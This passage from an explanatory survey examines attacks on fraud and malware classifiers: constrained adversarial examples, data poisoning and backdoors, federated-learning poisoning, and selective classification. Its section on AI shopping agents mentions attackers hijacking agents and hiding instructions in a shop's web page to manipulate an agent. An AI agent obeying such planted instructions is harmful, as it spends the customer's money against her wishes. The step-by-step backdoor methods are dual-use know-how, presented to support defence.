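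The result of 34 out of 36 is hard to connect to real payments. To protect customers, the dataset's publishers replaced 28 of its 30 fields with anonymous mixtures of the original ones, which a thief can't set directly. In Fok and colleagues' printed example, all 28 changed by 2.2, one of them from almost zero, while the amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53. They don't describe checking whether a real payment could produce such a record. The test also doesn't show how well an attack would carry over to another bank's model, because both models were trained on the same data.

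Recall stopped falling once the changes were larger than 2.2, probably because of how Fok and colleagues ran the attack. They suggest that bigger changes may push the frauds too far from the original data, but logistic regression adds up weighted fields, so a larger change in the right direction always lowers the score further. The 56% figure may therefore understate the model's weakness.

### FraudBench

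Zeng and colleagues designed FraudBench to measure how much assumptions like these affect the results. They attacked the same models on the same data in four ways:

- Unconstrained: the attack may change any field by up to a tenth of its standard deviation, in ten steps, without regard to validity.
- Filtered: the attack is the same, but a checker then discards every invalid record.
- Constrained: the attack repairs the record after each step, so that it obeys the main rules for that dataset.
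- Constrained and masked: the attack also leaves alone any field that a real attacker could not influence.

One dataset holds loans, and its main constraint is the formula for the monthly instalment:

instalment = loan × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

Here r is the monthly interest rate and t is the number of months. A $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332. If an attack lowers the loan to $9,800 without changing the instalment, the record is invalid, because the instalment should now be $325.50. The constrained attack recalculates the instalment after every step.

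For payment data, the main constraint is that categories such as card type must stay valid. A computer usually stores card type as one number per type, with 1 for the right type and 0 for the others. An attack that changes these numbers freely might produce a card that is 0.6 Visa and 0.4 Mastercard. The constrained attack sets the largest number to 1 and the rest to 0.

The mask depends on who supplies each field. A borrower can change the requested amount, stated income or purpose of the loan, but not the credit bureau's records. A fraudster can change the details of an online payment but not the platform's internal risk features.

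The table shows how many attacks on a neural network both changed its prediction and left a valid record, averaged over three runs.

| Data | Filtered | Constrained | Constrained and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The attack succeeded on about a tenth of the test records when it followed the validity rules from the start. A bank that tested its loan model with the filtered version would find about four successes and might conclude that the model was safe. The filtered version ignored the rules when it generated records, so nearly all of them were bound to fail the check.

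On the loan data, the attack had more successes when a mask restricted which fields it could change. It changed roughly 2,830 predictions with or without the mask. Without it, about a quarter of the altered records broke some other rule and so didn't count as successes, presumably because the attack had changed fields such as the number of open accounts, which can't exceed the total number of accounts. The mask kept those fields fixed, so every record stayed valid.

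On IEEE-CIS, the mask had the opposite effect and removed nearly all the successful attacks. Zeng and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the overlap between the fields an attacker can change and the fields the model relies on. Banks should therefore prefer features that come from their own records, much as a botnet detector does better with features tied to scanning. The 4.3 figure is only as reliable as the mask, though, which the researchers call conservative. The mask assumes that a fraudster can't influence the protected fields at all, but his earlier payments may change some of them.

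The loan figure is less alarming than it looks, for three reasons. The dataset covers loan defaults, not fraud. Some of the 2,832 may also be good borrowers whom the model now classifies as bad, which would not help a fraudster. And Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that altering a field can change the true answer. Someone who asks for a smaller loan may be less likely to default, whereas changing the details of a stolen-card payment does not make it legitimate.

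FraudBench also shows that the choice of test can change which model looks best. Zeng and colleagues used a separate attack that needs only the model's outputs, which let them include boosted trees. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network did best against the unconstrained attack, with a PR-AUC of 0.109, and the trees did worst, with 0.037. After filtering, the trees did best, with 0.548, and the neural network did worst, with 0.432. On the loan data, the best model changed from the trees to an average of several models.

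The neural network scored 0.433 on IEEE-CIS with no attack, almost the same as its filtered score, so the filtered ranking seems to show mainly which model is best when nobody is attacking. Zeng and colleagues didn't run this second attack with the constraints built in, so FraudBench does not yet show how boosted trees, the standard choice for payment fraud, would perform against a realistic attacker.

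They also compared defences for the neural network. The table gives its PR-AUC under the constrained and masked attack.

| Data | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

Adversarial training helped on all three. The gain on the loan data is large because the undefended score was only 0.105, below the 0.20 that random ranking would get. The other two gains are not much bigger than the variation between runs. As with malware, the test was also easy, because training and evaluation used the same kind of attack with the same size of change.

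Clipping replaces any value more than three standard deviations from the average with the value at that limit. It did not help the loan model and made the other two worse. This is not surprising, since the attack moves each field by at most a tenth of a standard deviation and seldom produces an extreme value. Clipping may also remove useful information, such as an unusually large payment.

With only three runs, some figures are very uncertain, especially for the public card data, where fraud is rarest. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that their limit on the size of each change, which is measured in standard deviations, isn't expressed in money. A thief would readily change the shop, the hour and the device completely if it cost him nothing, but he would resist cutting the amount from €900 to €90. A limit based on the profit he gives up would be more realistic.

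### When the customer makes the payment

Everything so far assumes that someone other than the customer makes the payment. In a customer-authorised scam, the criminal persuades the customer to make it. Suppose a man rings the shopper, claims to be from her bank's fraud department, and says thieves are emptying her account. He asks her to move €6,000 to a "safe" account, which belongs to an accomplice.

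A scam victim pays from her own phone, on her home network, and types in the one-time code herself, so nearly all the features that give away a thief look normal. The transfer is large and the recipient is new, but the same would be true if she were paying a deposit on a flat. Suppose one in 5,000 such transfers is a scam, and a model catches 60% of the scams while flagging 1% of the honest transfers. It would flag about 83 honest transfers for every scam it caught.

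Better features might improve that ratio, but the harder problem is acting on the score. In ordinary card fraud, the bank can ask the cardholder, who will say that she didn't make the payment. A scam victim will say that she did, and the scammer may have told her how to answer the bank's questions. Her confirmation is therefore weak evidence that the payment is safe. If the bank labels a scam payment "legitimate" because she confirmed it, the next model will be trained on a wrong label.

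A pause can still help because it gives the victim time to talk to someone else, and a specific warning ("your bank will never ask you to move money to keep it safe") may work better than a general one. But delays also annoy the honest majority of customers. How much a bank will spend on preventing scams also depends on who is legally required to repay the victim.

Malware can produce a similar situation without persuasion. In one type of fraud that Carminati, Santini and colleagues simulated, malware on the victim's device hijacks a legitimate transfer. The transfer comes from the usual address and session, and the customer did mean to pay somebody. Device features can't distinguish it from an honest transfer, so the bank has to look at the recipient.

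### When an AI agent makes the payment

AI agents that shop for customers can make honest payments look like fraud. If the shopper tells an agent to buy the headphones when the price drops below €200, the agent might pay at 3 a.m., from a server instead of her phone, seconds after reaching the shop. A feature such as "earlier payments from this device" would make her payment look fraudulent. If the bank ignores these signs for agents, criminals have a reason to pose as agents.

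*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* argues that the assumptions behind fraud systems built for human buyers may no longer be enough. It tests the design described earlier, which combines a fraud score with separate checks on the agent, only in simulation. The study starts with 1.3 million artificial card payments and assigns 1,422 simulated agents to the customers, each with an identity, a trust score, a spending limit and a list of permitted activities. It then adds 12,317 attack payments of five kinds.

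The system detected every payment in which someone abused an agent's spending authority or an agent went beyond its permitted activities. It also detected more than 99% of cases in which an attacker impersonated an agent or an agent behaved abnormally. These results are partly due to the simulation's design, which gives each agent an explicit limit that the system checks for violations.

The system had difficulty with legitimate agents that an attacker had taken over, detecting 72% of these attacks and approving 27% of the payments. The agent's identity is genuine and its purchases can stay within the limit, so a permissions check does not flag them. A criminal could also manipulate an agent without stealing anything, for instance by hiding instructions in a shop's web page. This resembles a scam, except that it deceives the agent instead of a person.

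Across all the test payments, the system approved 35% of the frauds and stopped 1.03% of the legitimate payments, either rejecting them or sending them for review. A little over a quarter of the payments it stopped were fraudulent. The frauds it stopped made up 83% of the fraudulent money, so the 35% figure overstates the harm from the ones it missed.

In the simulation's tests, adding features about past behaviour raised the F1 score from 52% to 67%, and agent-specific features added only two more points. But the agents were attached to payments that a program had generated to resemble human spending. Real agents may shop differently, so we can't tell from these results whether agents make behavioural features useless. A bank could reasonably keep separate histories for a customer and her agent, so that it compares the agent's purchases with the agent's earlier ones.

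### Defences outside the score

Extra authentication is the most familiar of these defenses. A thief who has only the card number can't supply the one-time code that a bank requests through 3-D Secure. The code is much less useful against criminals who trick the victim into revealing it, and it does nothing when the victim makes the payment themselves.

The checks can also give information away. In *The 3DS Oracle*, Faisal and Dibya (2026) found that the replies from one tested 3-D Secure setup could reveal something about a card before any payment. They want more uniform replies, but admit that asking everyone for a code would make more shoppers abandon their purchases. Shops face a similar choice when they refuse a payment, because a precise reason helps honest customers fix mistakes but also helps criminals choose their next attempt.

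Linking accounts, devices and recipients addresses a weakness of judging payments one at a time. He and Loh (2026), who work at the Southeast Asian platform company Grab, argue in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* that an organised group can't simultaneously operate on a large scale, keep its costs low and spread its takings over many recipients. Fake accounts and scripts get cheaper in bulk, but accounts that can receive money don't, because each one needs its own identity check or a new accomplice. Large groups therefore tend to send many payments to few recipients.

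Their method picks a weak signal, such as a phone whose owner has removed the manufacturer's restrictions. Plenty of honest people have such phones, so a bank can't refuse them all. But it can ask whether one merchant receives far more of these payments than chance would explain:

z = (share at the merchant − usual share) / √(usual share × (1 − usual share) / number of payments)

If 2% of all payments come from such phones, a merchant with 200 payments should have about 4 from them. If it has 40, z is about 18. But a merchant with only two payments, both from such phones, would already have a z of 9.9, so He and Loh pull the shares of small merchants towards the usual share before they calculate z.

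The method was tested on records of two real incidents. In the first, organised accounts abused promotional discounts. The weak signal alone was right about 16% of the time, while the method, with a threshold of z = 10, had precision above 91% and recall above 99%. The second was a case of card fraud in which only 56% of the known fraudsters showed the signal. The method found all of those but could not find the rest. Only 17% of the users it flagged were on the police's incomplete list, but a manual review put the true precision at 87% or more.

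These are good results for a method that needs no fraud labels. He and Loh say a company could publish the method safely, because evading it would make the fraud unprofitable. However, it was tested on only two past incidents, both involving the kind of organised group the theory describes. He and Loh also expect it to work less well where criminals can cash out cheaply without identity checks, as with some cryptocurrency services.

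Scams on instant payment systems may be a harder case too. In the Brazilian central bank's example described earlier, five victims' money went to just four mule accounts. One or two payments per account is too few for weak signals to build up, so a bank needs other evidence about the recipient. A new account that suddenly receives several thousand euros and forwards it within minutes is suspicious whatever the sender's payment looked like, but by the time the money moves on it may be too late.

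It is therefore more useful to make checks before the transfer, like those that Brazilian banks can make on the receiving account. Banks in Britain and the euro area compare the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. A mismatch can expose a false invoice. This check helps the shopper on the phone less, because the caller can give her the accomplice's real name and a story to explain it.

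## Can attackers corrupt the data a classifier learns from?

Attackers can tamper with the data or labels a classifier learns from, so that its next version makes mistakes that benefit them. Researchers call this poisoning. It is a realistic worry because the companies that train malware and fraud classifiers get much of their data from strangers.

### Where the training data comes from

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how attackers usually get files into a malware classifier's training data. A security company needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and it has particular trouble collecting enough harmless ones because there are so many versions of so many programs. It therefore gets files from platforms such as VirusTotal, where anyone can upload them. An attacker can't choose the labels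 of the files he uploads, because they come from the verdicts of antivirus products.

Antivirus companies' verdicts are not fully independent. In 2010, Kaspersky described an experiment in which it made 20 harmless files, marked ten of them as malicious in its own antivirus product, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies' products flagged the ten files. If companies copy each other, five matching verdicts may reflect only one company's judgment.

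Fraud models learn from customers' payments. A bank usually labels a payment as legitimate unless its investigators or the cardholder report it as fraud, so unreported fraud enters the training data as an example of honest behaviour.

Some customers also report fraud that didn't happen. Suppose the shopper receives her headphones but tells her bank that she never bought them. The bank may then record the purchase as fraud, even though she made it from her own phone and had it sent to her own address. If 340 of the 1,700 payments a bank has labelled as fraud are false disputes like this, the other 1,360 are real frauds. A model that catches 75% of the real frauds and flags none of the false disputes appears to catch only 60% of fraud. The bank might then lower its threshold for blocking payments and refuse more honest customers.

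The shopper only wants free headphones, so the damage to the model is a side effect. The bank could leave disputed payments that came from the customer's usual phone and address out of the training data, but then the model would learn less about criminals who take over a customer's phone.

### Three things an attacker might want

An attacker's crudest aim is to make the classifier less accurate overall. If a detector starts flagging popular harmless programs, its users may switch it off.

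A subtler attack shifts what the classifier treats as normal. Suppose a detector learns each month how many addresses a camera contacts per hour, and raises an alarm at more than three times the previous month's average. The camera normally contacts 10, so the limit starts at 30. A bot that keeps the camera at 30 for a month raises the limit to 90. If the bot always stays at the limit, the camera can contact 2,430 addresses an hour in the fifth month without an alarm. Keeping the original limit as a fixed ceiling would prevent this, but it might cause permanent false alarms if a firmware update made the camera contact more addresses.

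Google reported in 2018 that groups of spammers had made at least four large-scale attempts within a few months to skew Gmail's filter by marking large amounts of spam as "not spam". These attempts targeted a deployed classifier, whereas the evidence below on malware and payments comes from experiments.

The third aim is a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the classifier pass any case containing it. Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* reports that, in an experiment on online-shopping fraud, complex models were more vulnerable to backdoors, while simple ones were easier to degrade overall. Choosing a simpler model therefore doesn't remove the risk from corrupted training data.

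### Backdoors in malware classifiers

Severi and colleagues' attack works as follows:

1. The attacker picks a few features and a value for each, such as a particular file size. To choose them, he uses a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's score.
2. He gives harmless programs these values and uploads them. Antivirus products correctly label them harmless.
3. A security company trains on the files, and its classifier learns to treat the pattern as a sign of a harmless program.
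4. The attacker gives his malware the same values.

They tested this on a public collection of Windows programs with 600,000 training files. The table shows what happened to a boosted-tree classifier when 6,000 of those files (1%) were poisoned. The last column counts only malware that the classifier caught before the attack.

| What the attacker can do | Marked malware still caught |
|---|---|
| Set any feature, with full access to the model | Under 3% |
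| Edit 17 features, and query the model | 45% |
| Edit 17 features, and practise on an imitation | 55% |
| The same, with a fifth of the training data and a less conspicuous pattern | About 89% |

The 3% figure is the least realistic, because most features in this collection can't be edited directly in a working program. Severi and colleagues built a tool that sets the 17 editable features and tried it on 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs. Every harmless program it managed to mark kept its label, but only 61% to 66% of the marked malware still worked. That would be enough for an attacker, who can discard the broken programs.

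In the strongest version of the attack, the classifier's accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

Poisoning 1% of a commercial collection of 100 million files would take a million files. The attack in *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) needed to poison only 0.1% of the training set, about 100 harmless Android apps out of about 100,000. The attacker protects only his own malware, on the reasoning that a criminal gains little by helping his competitors. An algorithm searches for a pattern that makes the classifier label his malware family harmless but has as little effect as possible on other malware.

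Across ten malware families, 74% to 98% of the attacker's apps marked with the pattern went undetected, while the F1 score on unmarked apps stayed almost the same. The protection was not perfectly selective, since 9% to 66% of other malware carrying the pattern also went undetected. Yang and colleagues then built the pattern into working apps for three families, and 79% to 92.5% went undetected.

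An attacker who had only a tenth of the training data did less well, with a success rate of 95% for one family but 49% for another. With a fifth of the data, the success rate was at least 78% for all three families tested.

This selectivity also makes the backdoor harder to detect. The best detector tested trains thousands of small models, half of them with random backdoors, and learns to tell the two halves apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.96 against a backdoor that protected all malware and 0.52 to 0.55 against the selective kind.

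Yang and colleagues used apps from 2015 and 2016 and split them at random so that changes over time wouldn't affect the results. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how long a backdoor would last if the company kept retraining on newer apps. An attacker might have to keep uploading marked files to maintain it.

### Teaching a bank to accept theft

*Fraud Detection Under Siege*, by Paladini, Monti and colleagues, simulates a payment attack in which each successful theft also poisons the bank's model. The criminal can see the victim's past transfers and tests each new transfer on his own imitation of the model, as in the 2020 study by Carminati, Santini and colleagues. If the bank's model accepts a transfer, the bank stores it as legitimate and retrains on it, and the criminal tries a larger amount next time.

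Paladini and colleagues tested six models on real transfers from an Italian bank, plus added frauds, most of them invented. In the experiment, the attacker targeted 30 customers for two months.

| What the criminal knows | Average amount stolen |
|---|---|
| The victims' past transfers | €41,995 to €349,876 |
| Also the model's features and retraining schedule | €50,892 to €388,342 |
| Everything about the model | €213,026 to €1,029,231 |

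An attacker with limited knowledge made only 0.01% to 0.025% of the transfers in the data. He needs so few because they involve only his victims, and the model compares each customer with their own past.

I have two doubts about these sums. Retraining every week instead of every two weeks made no substantial difference to the attack's success, so it is hard to tell how much the attacker stole through poisoning and how much he would have stolen anyway by evading the model with growing amounts. The simulation also assumes that the thefts from a victim stop only when the model flags a transfer. A total of €388,342 means the average victim has lost almost €13,000, and many people would notice that and call the bank, which would then correct the labels.

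The models wrongly flagged 4% to 9% of honest transfers, an unusually high rate. A bank that set its threshold to flag fewer transfers would probably be easier to fool.

Paladini and colleagues' defence takes random honest transfers, keeps the amount and time, and changes details that a thief has trouble copying, such as the recipient and the internet connection. If the model still accepts an altered transfer, the defence labels it as fraud and adds it to the training data. For a boosted-tree model, this almost completely stopped criminals with limited knowledge. Against a criminal who knew everything, including the defence, it generally cut losses by 18% to 84%. For one of the six models, however, losses were sometimes higher with the defence than without it. False alarms also rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the model.

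### Training together without sharing data

A company could rely less on strangers' uploads if it could learn from other companies' or customers' devices, but banks can't freely pass around customers' payments, and few households want to send their traffic to a manufacturer. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, defines federated learning as a way for several parties to train a shared model without exchanging raw data. In its simplest form it works like this:

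1. A coordinator sends the current model to all participants, for example home gateways.
2. Each participant trains the model further on its own data.
3. Each sends back the changes to the model's weights, but not the data.
4. The coordinator averages the changes, usually counting participants with more data more heavily, and applies the result.
5. The cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

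*FedP3E* (2025) cites several studies that found federated learning effective for malware detection, including one on the IoT-23 traffic collection. The model changes that participants share can still reveal something about their data, so federated learning doesn't settle every question of privacy law.

### What pooling payment data gains

When a criminal moves money through accounts at five banks, each bank sees only part of the trail. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* (2025), an experiment with the Bank of England, measured how much a wider view helps to detect such crime. The full report, BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, describes a simulated country with 1.8 million accounts, 308 million transactions and eight banks. Each bank saw everything about its own customers. The operator of the payment system that connects the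 banks saw only the time, amount, purpose and coded account identifiers of payments in its system.

The operator gave every account a risk score, which the banks used as an extra feature in their own models. Each model flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts, and the table gives the share of all money-laundering accounts that each model caught.

| Schemes | Banks alone | Operator alone | Banks with the operator's scores |
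|---|---|---|---|
| Like those in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The BIS Innovation Hub calls the overall gain "material, but small". About 1% of accounts in the simulation were illicit, and each model flagged the same share, so even with the 49% result, about half of the flagged accounts were honest. The scores helped most with schemes spread over many accounts at different banks, and much less when criminals mixed in cash or other payment methods. Experts designed the laundering schemes, and real launderers may behave differently.

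Hertha also did not test federated learning, because the operator sees payments between banks directly. If the banks only averaged their models, nobody would see the whole trail of payments, so we can't assume the same gain.

Labels make a large difference to detection. Models trained without examples of past cases found only 6% of illicit accounts, while the operator's model, which learned from such examples, found 39%. The operator would depend on banks to report whether the accounts it flagged were illicit. A bank that closed its investigations carelessly would send wrong labels and worsen the scores every other bank received.

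### One dishonest participant

Federated learning makes poisoning easier in one respect, because the coordinator can't inspect the data behind a participant's changes. Suppose nine of ten gateways submit an increase of 0.2 to the weight for "unfamiliar addresses contacted", and the tenth, which has been hacked, submits a decrease of 9.8. The average change is −0.8, so one participant has made the weight fall instead of rise. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) cites earlier research finding that one dishonest participant can severely damage a shared model.

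The coordinator could use the median, which here is 0.2, so the hacked gateway has no effect. But honest participants also differ. If four gateways in homes with cameras propose a change of 1.0 and six in homes without them propose no change, the median is 0, and the model learns nothing from the cameras. *FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) describes the same problem with other robust methods, such as dropping the highest and lowest values before averaging, and adds that these methods remain vulnerable to stealthy attacks.

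His own method gives less weight to changes far from the median and tolerates small differences. He tested it on three datasets with up to 40% of participants malicious. It stayed accurate under large malicious changes that left plain averaging little better than guessing, and it beat other robust methods by up to 42 percentage points. Under stealthy attacks it only matched plain averaging. The tests measured accuracy, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged.

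An attacker may not need to control a participant in the training. In 2020, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues showed that infected IoT devices could plant a backdoor in a federated traffic detector by sending small amounts of malicious traffic while their gateways were training it. The gateways followed the procedure correctly, so checking that each one runs the right software would not have stopped the attack.

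### Protecting the training data

Companies that train on their own collections can record where each file came from, when it arrived and which products labelled it. They can then limit how many files they accept from each source, and remove all files from a source that turns out to be malicious. With a limit of 100 files per uploader, an attacker would need 1,000 accounts to add 100,000 files. That would probably not stop botnet operators, who already control far more than 1,000 devices.

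Another precaution is to wait before training on new data. A month's delay gives antivirus companies time to correct mistaken labels and gives victims time to report stolen money, so it should work fairly well against the bank attack. It doesn't help against the backdoored Windows files, because those are harmless, so their labels will never change. The delay also leaves the classifier a month behind new attacks.

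A company can also look for suspicious files in the training data. Severi and colleagues tested an algorithm that removes unusual files. Against one conspicuous pattern, it removed all 6,000 poisoned files along with about 11,000 harmless ones, and the classifier again caught 99% of the marked malware. Against a pattern chosen to resemble ordinary harmless programs, it found only 204 poisoned files. That pattern did much less damage, and the classifier caught 83% of the marked malware even before any clean-up, but an attacker could make up for this by uploading more files. The algorithm worked only when it was limited to the 32 most important features, and it found about 1% of the poisoned files when given all of them.

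Before release, the company can compare each new model with the previous one on a test set that people have checked by hand and outsiders cannot add to. The company would notice a general loss of accuracy this way, but not a backdoor, because none of the test files contain the attacker's pattern. The test set also becomes less informative as malware changes unless someone updates it.

It may be more useful to run the old model alongside the new one for a few weeks and investigate files that only the old one flags. The old model may predate the poisoned files, unlike the clone that Taddeo and colleagues recommended. Many of the flagged files will be false alarms that the new model has fixed, so somebody has to sort through them. An attacker who spreads uploads over a year could also get the pattern into both models.

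## When should the classifier leave the decision to a person?

Many of the safeguards described so far depend on people checking individual cases, and there are never enough people to check them all. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 malware samples a day. The classifier has to decide nearly all the other cases alone, so it matters a great deal which ones reach a person.

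### Deciding the easy cases and referring the rest

In selective classification, the classifier decides cases where its confidence is above a threshold and refers the rest to a person. A confidence function computes the confidence of each prediction. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest such function is the distance from 0.5, so confidence is high for a payment that scores 0.02 or 0.98 and low for one that scores 0.55.

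When a classifier leaves some cases to a person, coverage is the share of cases it decides itself, and selective risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong.

Suppose two detectors classify the same ten files and each gets eight right. The first has its lowest confidence on its two mistakes. The second makes its mistakes on the files that rank first and sixth in its confidence, counting from the highest.

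| Files decided | Coverage | Risk, first detector | Risk, second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 80% | 0% | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 100% |

The two detectors have the same accuracy, but they differ in which files they refer to an analyst who has time for only two. The first refers both of its mistakes, and a careful analyst can correct them. The second refers two files that it had judged correctly, so the analyst's work changes nothing and both mistakes stand.

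Averaging the risk over all ten levels of coverage gives 0.03 for the first detector and 0.36 for the second. The first detector's ranking is the best possible, because it puts the two mistakes last. The difference of 0.33 is the second detector's excess risk, which measures how far its ranking is from the best possible one.

Calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking. If the second detector gave every file a confidence of 80%, it would be perfectly calibrated on these ten files, but the analyst couldn't tell which two to check.

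### Comparing a new file with old ones

A detector with only two labels has to put every file under one of them, however unfamiliar the file is. Barbero and colleagues improved Transcend, an earlier framework that measures how well a new file fits the label it received. Their version, Transcendent, works roughly like this:

1. The operator sets aside some labelled files that the detector did not learn from.
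2. A formula scores how unusual each of these files is for its class.
3. When a new file arrives, the detector labels it, and the formula scores how unusual it is for that label.
4. The score becomes a p-value, the share of the earlier files in that class that are at least as unusual.
5. If the p-value is below the threshold for that class, the system withholds the label and quarantines the file.

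Suppose the detector labels a new app harmless, but only 12 of 1,000 earlier harmless apps are at least as unusual as the new one. The p-value is 0.012, which is below a threshold of 0.05, so the app goes to an analyst.

The statistical theory behind this, conformal prediction, can guarantee a chosen error rate as long as new cases resemble the old ones. Malware keeps changing, so Transcend gives up the guarantee and uses a low p-value as a sign that new cases no longer resemble the old ones.

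The original Transcend retrained the detector once for every training file. Barbero and colleagues estimated that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on the collection they used. One of their versions, which sets aside a single group of files, took 11.5 hours. Another took about 36 hours. It divides the files into ten groups, trains a detector without each group in turn, and takes a majority vote.

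The tests of these versions used Drebin, the Android detector from earlier sections, and about 259,000 apps. Drebin was trained on apps from 2014 and classified apps from the next four years. When it decided every app, its F1 score averaged about 0.48. With the voting version, it averaged 0.95 on the apps it decided. When Drebin's ordinary probabilities determined which decisions to withhold, with the data divided the same way, the F1 score was only 0.53. On average, the new versions withheld about 26 apps a day, within the capacity of 80, though the number rose over the years.

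For two of Barbero and colleagues' versions, the F1 score on the withheld apps was zero in every month, so the detector, Drebin, had missed all the malware among them. They conclude that Drebin would have misclassified every withheld app. But F1 ignores harmless apps that a detector correctly passes, so Drebin may have judged some of the withheld apps correctly.

The method also depends on how the formula defines "unusual". For Drebin, an app is unusual if it lies close to the line that separates the two classes. A new kind of malware that lands far over on the harmless side would get a high p-value, so no analyst would see it.

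A research group in Florence that works on safety-critical systems has a more general version of the idea, the "fail-controlled" classifier, which is designed to withhold as many of its wrong answers as possible. Engineers can build one by wrapping an existing classifier in software that doesn't need access to its internals. One kind of wrapper checks each input before classification, another checks the output, and a third computes several measures of uncertainty and learns which combinations usually accompany mistakes.

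A classifier can safely withhold an answer only if the system around it has a safe fallback. An industrial machine can stop until somebody inspects it. A bank can hold a transfer for a while, but a shopper at a checkout needs an answer right away.

### AURORA

Barbero and colleagues tested Transcendent on Android apps with only one detector. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) introduced AURORA, a test of whether a classifier's confidence stays reliable over time, in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification*. They have since extended it to more classifiers and later data.

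Herzog and colleagues compared ten classifiers on a main dataset of 224,965 Android apps. Some classifiers had more than one way of computing confidence, which made sixteen confidence functions in all, and the researchers ran each one five times. The classifiers learned from the apps of 2021 and then judged new ones month by month until December 2024. The first six months of new apps were used only to set thresholds, which left 30 months of results. After judging each month's apps, a classifier received the correct labels for the 50, 100, 200 or 400 it was least sure about, depending on the labeling budget, and was updated with them.

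The table gives six of the sixteen at 400 labels a month. The last column excludes apps that the system withheld because its confidence was below a threshold. Each month the researchers set the threshold at the level that would have withheld an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months.

| Classifier and confidence function | F1, all apps | Excess risk (×100) | F1, apps decided |
|---|---|---|---|
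| DRMD, output probability | 43.5% | 5.41 | 43.6% |
| DeepDrebin, output probability | 38.5% | 4.53 | 31.1% |
| DeepDrebin, Transcendent with voting | 38.4% | 4.70 | 45.4% |
| HCC, output probability | 39.1% | 5.36 | 25.8% |
| HCC, comparison with similar known apps | 39.1% | 7.12 | 43.2% |
| CADE, distance from the centre of a class | 38.3% | 8.20 | 42.5% |

DRMD, which learns to classify and to withhold decisions at the same time, had the highest F1 score at every budget. But DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features, always had the lowest excess risk, either alone or with Transcendent. Among the 1% of apps on which DRMD was most confident, it misclassified 13%, a higher error rate than for its decisions overall. An analyst who reviewed only doubtful cases would have missed those mistakes.

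CADE's distance measure did even worse. It is based on the assumption that a classifier makes its mistakes on apps far from the typical examples of a class, but the mistakes were concentrated close to them. Among the 1% of apps with the highest confidence by this measure, the classifier got 16.8% wrong.

None of the sixteen confidence functions ranked more than 31% of a month's mistakes among the 400 least certain apps. Choosing 400 apps at random would have caught about 12%. Good functions therefore more than doubled the number of mistakes analysts could catch in the same time, but analysts would still have missed most mistakes.

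Withholding doubtful apps lowered the F1 score on the remaining apps for nine of the sixteen functions at 400 labels, and for nine or ten at the smaller label budgets. The score fell because the withheld apps included many correct detections of malware, as well as more than their share of mistakes.

Suppose a detector classifies 1,000 apps. It flags 60 malicious apps and 40 harmless ones, and misses another 60 malicious apps. Its error rate is 10% and its F1 score is 0.55. It then withholds its decision on 40 of the flagged apps, 25 of them malicious. Its error rate on the other 960 improves to 8.9%, but its F1 score worsens to 0.45 because 25 of its 60 correct detections no longer count.

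If an analyst then judges the 40 withheld apps correctly, the combined F1 score of the detector and analyst rises to 0.59. Herzog and colleagues warn that their figure for the remaining apps doesn't estimate this combined score. The drop in F1 is therefore a problem for an operator who ignores or deletes withheld apps, but much less of a problem for one whose analysts review them.

HCC's results depend heavily on the confidence function, since its two rows in the table come from identical predictions. When the system used HCC's output probability, it withheld 10% of the apps, and the F1 score on the rest was 13 points lower than on all apps. When it compared each app with similar known ones, it withheld 16% and the score was 4 points higher, although this function was worse at ranking mistakes.

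Every classifier's F1 score declined on this dataset, typically by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month, despite 400 new labels every month. At the lower rate, the loss over 30 months would be about 24 points. The confidence rankings also got worse for 13 of the 16 functions. By the last six months, the HCC function that compares apps with known ones was slightly worse than chance at telling mistakes from correct answers.

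The workload also drifted from the target of 400 apps a month, which was 11.7% of new apps on average. Most functions withheld somewhat less, but one of CADE's withheld 23.6%, which would have doubled the analysts' work.

These results didn't all hold on three older Android datasets, where the researchers tested five of the methods. Performance declined mildly on one and stayed flat or improved on the other two. On two of the three, the same method, with or without Transcendent, usually led on both F1 and excess risk. The main dataset is probably the best guide to present conditions because it is the newest and has a realistic share of malware. But it leaves out apps that exactly one antivirus product flagged, which are likely to be among the hardest to judge. The simulated analysts never make mistakes and label apps immediately, whereas real labels can take weeks to settle.

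AURORA also covers Android, not IoT devices. All its classifiers use features such as an app's permissions, which a router program doesn't have, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a Mirai detector would do. Confidence might stay reliable for longer on IoT malware because so much of it reuses the same source code, or it might become unreliable sooner because operators recompile so often. Only running the test would show which. The same method would work for IoT malware, since it needs only dated files, the detector's confidence and the correct labels. The ELF files in EMBER2024 would be enough for a small version, though not all of them are IoT malware and they span little more than a year.

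### How many payments can analysts review?

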